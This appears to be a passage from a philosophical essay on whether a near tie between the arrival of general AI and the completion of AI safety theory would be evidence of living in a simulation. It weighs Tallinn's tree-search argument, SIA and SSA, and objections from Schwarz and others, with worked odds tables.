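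Simulators short of computing power could also run simulations that need less of it. *Simulation Inferences* describes shortcuts such as storing repeated patterns instead of recalculating them, or simulating only one planet or a few minds. As a comparison, it notes that imitating an old games console accurately takes a processor about ten times as fast as imitating it roughly. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, argue that simulations needing little computing power should outnumber more demanding ones for this reason. They expect many to cover only the origin of the first general AI. If they are right, tight limits on computation would reduce the total number of simulations but increase the proportion set at a time like ours.

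### Tallinn's argument

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, gave a reason why superintelligent machines might simulate such times. Tallinn (2012), in *Why Now?*, a talk at the institute's annual conference, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The Singularity may be the most important event since the Big Bang, and the era after it should last at least a trillion trillion times as long as the era before. To be alive just beforehand looks like astonishing luck.
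2. People should expect to have common experiences rather than rare ones. A driver is more likely to be in a slow lane than a fast one, because slow lanes hold more cars.
3. Simulated experiences count as well as physical ones. If simulations of the years before the Singularity are common enough, living in those years is not surprising.
4. Superintelligences have a motive to run them. They may want to communicate with others that are too far away to reach, and could do so by simulating them.
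5. They don't know which others exist, so they have to search through the superintelligences that could exist, including the histories that could produce them.
6. An efficient search reuses shared history. The program simulates one history up to the creation of a superintelligence, goes back a step, changes something and runs forward again. It then goes back two steps, and so on.
7. The histories form a tree whose branches multiply towards the end, so most of the simulated moments come shortly before the Singularity.

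Tallinn illustrates the first step with a lottery. Someone who wins at odds of one in ten should be glad, but at odds of one in 10^60 they should suspect they have misunderstood the rules.

He acknowledged a weak point in the second step. If the universe is infinite, every kind of experience may occur infinitely often, and it's unclear what it means for one to be more common than another. He answered that people lose lotteries more often than they win them, so frequency seems to matter anyway. He presented the whole account as a hypothesis and expected others to think of more convincing ones.

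Tallinn's tree explains why he found himself in 2012, when general AI was at least 14 years away, only if the branches multiply slowly. If their number doubles every year, only about one simulated moment in a thousand comes more than ten years before the end. If it doubles every day, almost everyone in the simulation is within days of the Singularity. Superintelligences might also spend most of their computing power simulating one another as they are now, and very little simulating their ancestors.

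### What the tree shows under SIA and SSA

Whether the tree makes our position less surprising depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should take your existence to favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain.

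The two rules can give very different chances that we live in a simulation. For example, there might be two equally plausible hypotheses. On one, our civilisation is the only one and is never simulated. On the other, it exists once in reality and 999 times in simulations. If the class is people at our stage of history, SSA leaves the two hypotheses equally likely, so the chance that we live in a simulation is just under 50 per cent. SIA favours the second hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, because it contains 1,000 times as many people in our situation, so the chance rises to 99.8 per cent. *will an agi asi adopt the doomsday argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an AI that reasoned by SIA would favour the simulation hypothesis in the same way.

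SIA therefore favours Tallinn's tree, but much less than one would expect. We know roughly what stage of history we are at, so SIA counts only the copies of that stage, whether or not it is the most crowded part of the tree. In the table, every history passes through four stages, or five if one more follows ours, and each tree doubles its branches at every stage.

| What the simulators run | Copies of our stage | Stages simulated in total | Share at our stage |
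|---|---|---|---|
| A tree that ends at our stage | 8 | 15 | 53% |
| A tree that continues for one more stage | 8 | 31 | 26% |
| Eight separate histories that end at our stage | 8 | 32 | 25% |

SIA treats all three as equally well supported, because each contains eight copies of our stage. SSA's result depends on the reference class. If the class is everyone in the simulations, SSA favours the tree by about two to one. If it contains only people at our stage, SSA doesn't favour the tree, because everyone in the class is at our stage in every row.

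If simulators had limited computing power, SIA would favour Tallinn's tree over separate histories. With enough power for 16 stages, they could run four separate histories, which contain four copies of our stage, or the first tree, which contains eight. But they could get 16 copies by working out the early history statistically and simulating only our stage. By the same logic, the best-supported hypothesis would be that they simulate only copies of you, unless we gave it a very low prior probability. The support for Tallinn's tree therefore depends mostly on prior judgements about what simulators are likely to do, which nobody knows.

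### Being close to the Singularity

Tallinn's argument is about living near the Singularity, whether or not safety theory is finished in time. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* turns it into a comparison of probabilities. At least 100 billion people have lived, and perhaps 1,000 were among the first to try to influence the creation of superintelligent AI. A random person would therefore have a one-in-100-million chance of being one of them. Simulators who wanted to know what kind of AI would result might simulate those people's thoughts especially often, so a simulated person would have a much better chance of being one of them.

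The conclusion looks almost absurd when worked out in numbers. If half of all simulated people were early AI researchers, being one would multiply the odds of living in a simulation by 50 million, and someone who began 1 per cent sure would end up more than 99.999 per cent sure.

A commenter replied that everybody is special in some way. Someone called Alex learns nothing from being called Alex. If there are 100 million features that each belong to one person in 100 million, the average person has one of them. People who choose the feature after looking at their own lives will therefore find striking coincidences whether or not they are being simulated. The post's author answered that influence over the most consequential event in history is not an arbitrary feature like a name. That is reasonable, but many people have believed they were living through such an event.

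### From a special time to a near tie

The narrower claim is that if safety theory and general AI were finished at nearly the same time, the timing itself would be a reason to suspect that we live in a simulation. One advantage of this claim is that people can define a near tie before they know either date. The claim does not appear to have been published in detail. The nearest argument is in *Our Reality*, a 2025 LessWrong post, which proposes that an AI with some arbitrary goal is simulating us to learn what rivals it may meet as it expands through space. The post argues that the more kinds of superintelligence a civilisation might create, the more often such an AI would simulate it.

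From that idea, one can construct an argument about ties:

1. A superintelligence wants to know how often civilisations like ours produce Friendly AI.
2. If safety theory always comes far too late in a certain kind of civilisation, a few simulations are enough to show this.
3. If the result could go either way, the superintelligence needs many more simulations to estimate the proportions.
4. Simulated people are therefore more likely than unsimulated people to live through a close race.
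5. Observing a close race is then evidence of being simulated.

The third step follows from ordinary statistics. Estimating a proportion p with a standard error of one percentage point requires p(1 − p)/0.0001 trials. That is 99 trials if 1 per cent of them produce Friendly AI, and 2,500 if half do.

### How much a tie would change the odds

Without any simulators, a tie would be rare in the race model introduced earlier. The model's median waits are 20 years for general AI and 30 for safety theory. A tie here means that the two waits are within 10 per cent of each other, so if general AI took 20 years, safety theory would have to take between about 18 and 22. This requires the difference between the logarithms of the two waits to lie between −0.095 and 0.095. As before, this difference has a mean of 0.405 and a standard deviation of 1, so a tie happens about 7 per cent of the time.

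If half of all simulations end in a tie, a tie is about 7 times as likely in a simulation as in reality (0.5/0.07), so observing one multiplies the odds of being in a simulation by about 7. Someone who started at 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 99) would move to nearly 7 per cent (odds of about 7 to 99).

If the two waits have a correlation of 0.8, ties happen 11 per cent of the time without simulators, so the factor falls to about 4.5.

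| Chance of a simulation before the tie | After a tie, independent waits | After a tie, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 7% | 4% |
| 10% | 44% | 33% |
| 33% | 78% | 69% |

The starting probability that we live in a simulation matters more than the tie. Even if every simulation ended in a tie, seeing one would multiply the odds that we are simulated by only about 14, assuming independent waits. That would raise a probability of 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. SIA and SSA mainly affect the starting probability. For any given starting probability, both multiply the odds by the same factor, because both compare how common ties are among simulated and unsimulated people.

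### Whether simulators would want ties

The figure of one half is an assumption, and the argument from statistics does not support it, because a race can be uncertain without ending in a close finish. In the race model with equal medians of 30 years, each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning, which is when a superintelligence would need the most simulations. But if the two waiting times are independent, only 7.6 per cent of these races end in a tie, because one side usually wins by years. If simulators ran only such races, a tie would multiply the odds that we live in a simulation by 1.09, raising a probability of 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

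Simulators would produce many more ties only if they chose histories for their close finishes. Tallinn's tree search might favor such histories. If the program goes back to a few months before the end and changes a detail, the winner is likely to change only if the race was already close, so a search for different outcomes might return repeatedly to close races. But if the purpose were only to produce a variety of superintelligences, the program could also make changes decades earlier, when small differences had more time to grow.

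Simulators who instead wanted an accurate record of their own past would produce ties only if that past had one. A comment in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* proposes that civilisations with Friendly AI run most of the simulations, because they want to bring back the people of the past. If so, we should expect to live in a lucky world where Friendly AI is more likely than it seems. If only 3 per cent of such simulations ended in a tie, observing one would more than halve the odds that we live in a simulation.

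*Our Reality* lists several reasons why superintelligences might not run simulations of this type. They might be able to predict one another without simulating anyone's history, or calculate that they will probably never meet. An efficient simulation might also contain no conscious people. A commenter compared this to engineering, where designers test a car in software without simulating its molecules. A much cruder model of society might be enough to show what kind of AI humans would build.

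Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, doubts that we are entitled to assume anything about simulators' aims. For all anyone knows, computers that run simulations arise by chance and have no owners. If so, nobody can say whether a tie is more or less likely in a simulation, and the factor could be above or below 1.

### What people would actually observe

So far, people can observe only forecasts, and a forecast of a close finish is much weaker evidence than a close finish itself. Suppose forecasters predict a close finish in 30 per cent of the cases that end in one and in 20 per cent of the others. If half of simulations and a tenth of real histories end in a close finish, the forecast appears in 25 per cent of simulations and 21 per cent of real histories. It therefore multiplies the odds that we live in a simulation by only about 1.2.

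Even an actual tie might be hard to observe from inside a simulation. Turchin and colleagues expect most simulations of this period to end soon after the Singularity, once the simulators have learned what they wanted to know. If nine out of ten simulations that reached a tie stopped before anyone could recognise it, people would see a tie in 5 per cent of simulations and 7 per cent of real histories. Seeing a tie would then be slight evidence that the world is real, and this evidence would grow stronger the longer the world continued afterwards.

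A more ordinary explanation for a close finish is that people respond to danger, which the race model leaves out by treating the two dates as the results of separate efforts. As general AI comes closer, companies and governments have more reason to fund safety research and to hold back a system that isn't ready, and both responses bring the dates together. Anthropic responded this way on a small scale when it postponed a training run and moved staff to safety work.

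To see how large the effect could be, suppose that when general AI is ready first, its developers hold it back until safety theory is finished, as long as this adds no more than 50 per cent to the time general AI took. If general AI took four years, they would hold it back for up to two more. Every race in which safety theory would have finished up to 50 per cent later than general AI then ends in a tie, which raises the share of ties from 7 to 19 per cent. A tie would then multiply the odds of a simulation by 2.6 instead of 7. If developers never released a general AI until safety theory was finished, a tie would be unremarkable.

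### Whether to start as high as 1 per cent

Some philosophers deny that a large number of simulated people would make it likely that we are simulated ourselves. Schwarz argues that simulation scenarios resemble the idea that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow. The evidence doesn't rule that idea out, but a reasonable person gives it almost no credence, because otherwise no observation could support any prediction. He also thinks most possible simulations would produce much poorer and more chaotic experiences than ours, so the order we see is some further evidence that we aren't in one.

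Schwarz adds that the usual argument that we live in a simulation undermines itself. It relies on what we know about brains, computers and physics to show that simulated people are common, but if we live in a simulation, many of the observations behind that knowledge may be misleading. Physics might similarly imply that random fluctuations produce huge numbers of short-lived brains with experiences exactly like ours. We don't conclude that we are such brains, because we learned the physics by living on a planet. He therefore rejects the principle that you are equally likely to be any observer with your experiences.

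This reasoning is weaker if, as the philosopher David Chalmers argues, tables and trees in a simulation are real objects made of computation. Most of what people learn about their world would then be true, and they would be wrong only in thinking that nothing lies outside it. Schwarz accepts that believing we live in a simulation may be coherent in this case, but he still finds it implausible. He also admits that his low starting probability begs the question against anyone who already believes it. If that probability were one in a million, a tie would raise it to about seven in a million.

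Another objection is that even if simulated people are common, we could not be any of the ones our descendants would create, because future historians could not reproduce every detail of the present. If a woman is looking at a letter that she will burn tonight, and no record of it survives, nobody in a later reconstruction is likely to see the same letter. So if the story that includes those descendants is true, she can identify herself as the original. The number of simulated people in that story would then give her no reason to doubt it.

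The objection works only within that one story. Other worlds with a similar structure could contain a simulation that happens to include exactly this woman and this letter. To decide how likely she is to live in one of them, she has to judge how plausible such worlds were before she looked at the evidence. The argument that we live in a simulation can therefore survive, but it rests on a judgement about the plausibility of whole worlds, which is much harder to defend than a count of simulated people. It also no longer requires the simulators to be our descendants. Turchin and colleagues argue that aliens would be more likely simulators anyway, since they might invent civilisations like ours to learn why they had met no others.

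Evidence from our own future would be hard to interpret too. Bostrom wrote that if we create ancestor simulations, we would have to conclude that we live in one, because the first two of his three propositions would then look false. Thomas (2021) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that creating them need not raise the odds that we are simulated, although he thinks on other grounds that we probably are. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains that most simulations probably don't contain simulations of their own. People running billions of simulations would therefore have some reason to think that they were not in one.

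Neither Bostrom nor Tallinn thinks that living in a simulation should greatly change how people behave. Bostrom says ordinary study would still be the best guide to a simulated world. Tallinn argues that simulators presumably care about the results, so actions inside a simulation have consequences outside it. He also argues that some copies of us live in the physical universe, where nobody is supervising. Someone who raised their estimate of the probability of a simulation from 1 per cent to 7 per cent after a tie would still think there was a 93 per cent chance that the race had been real.
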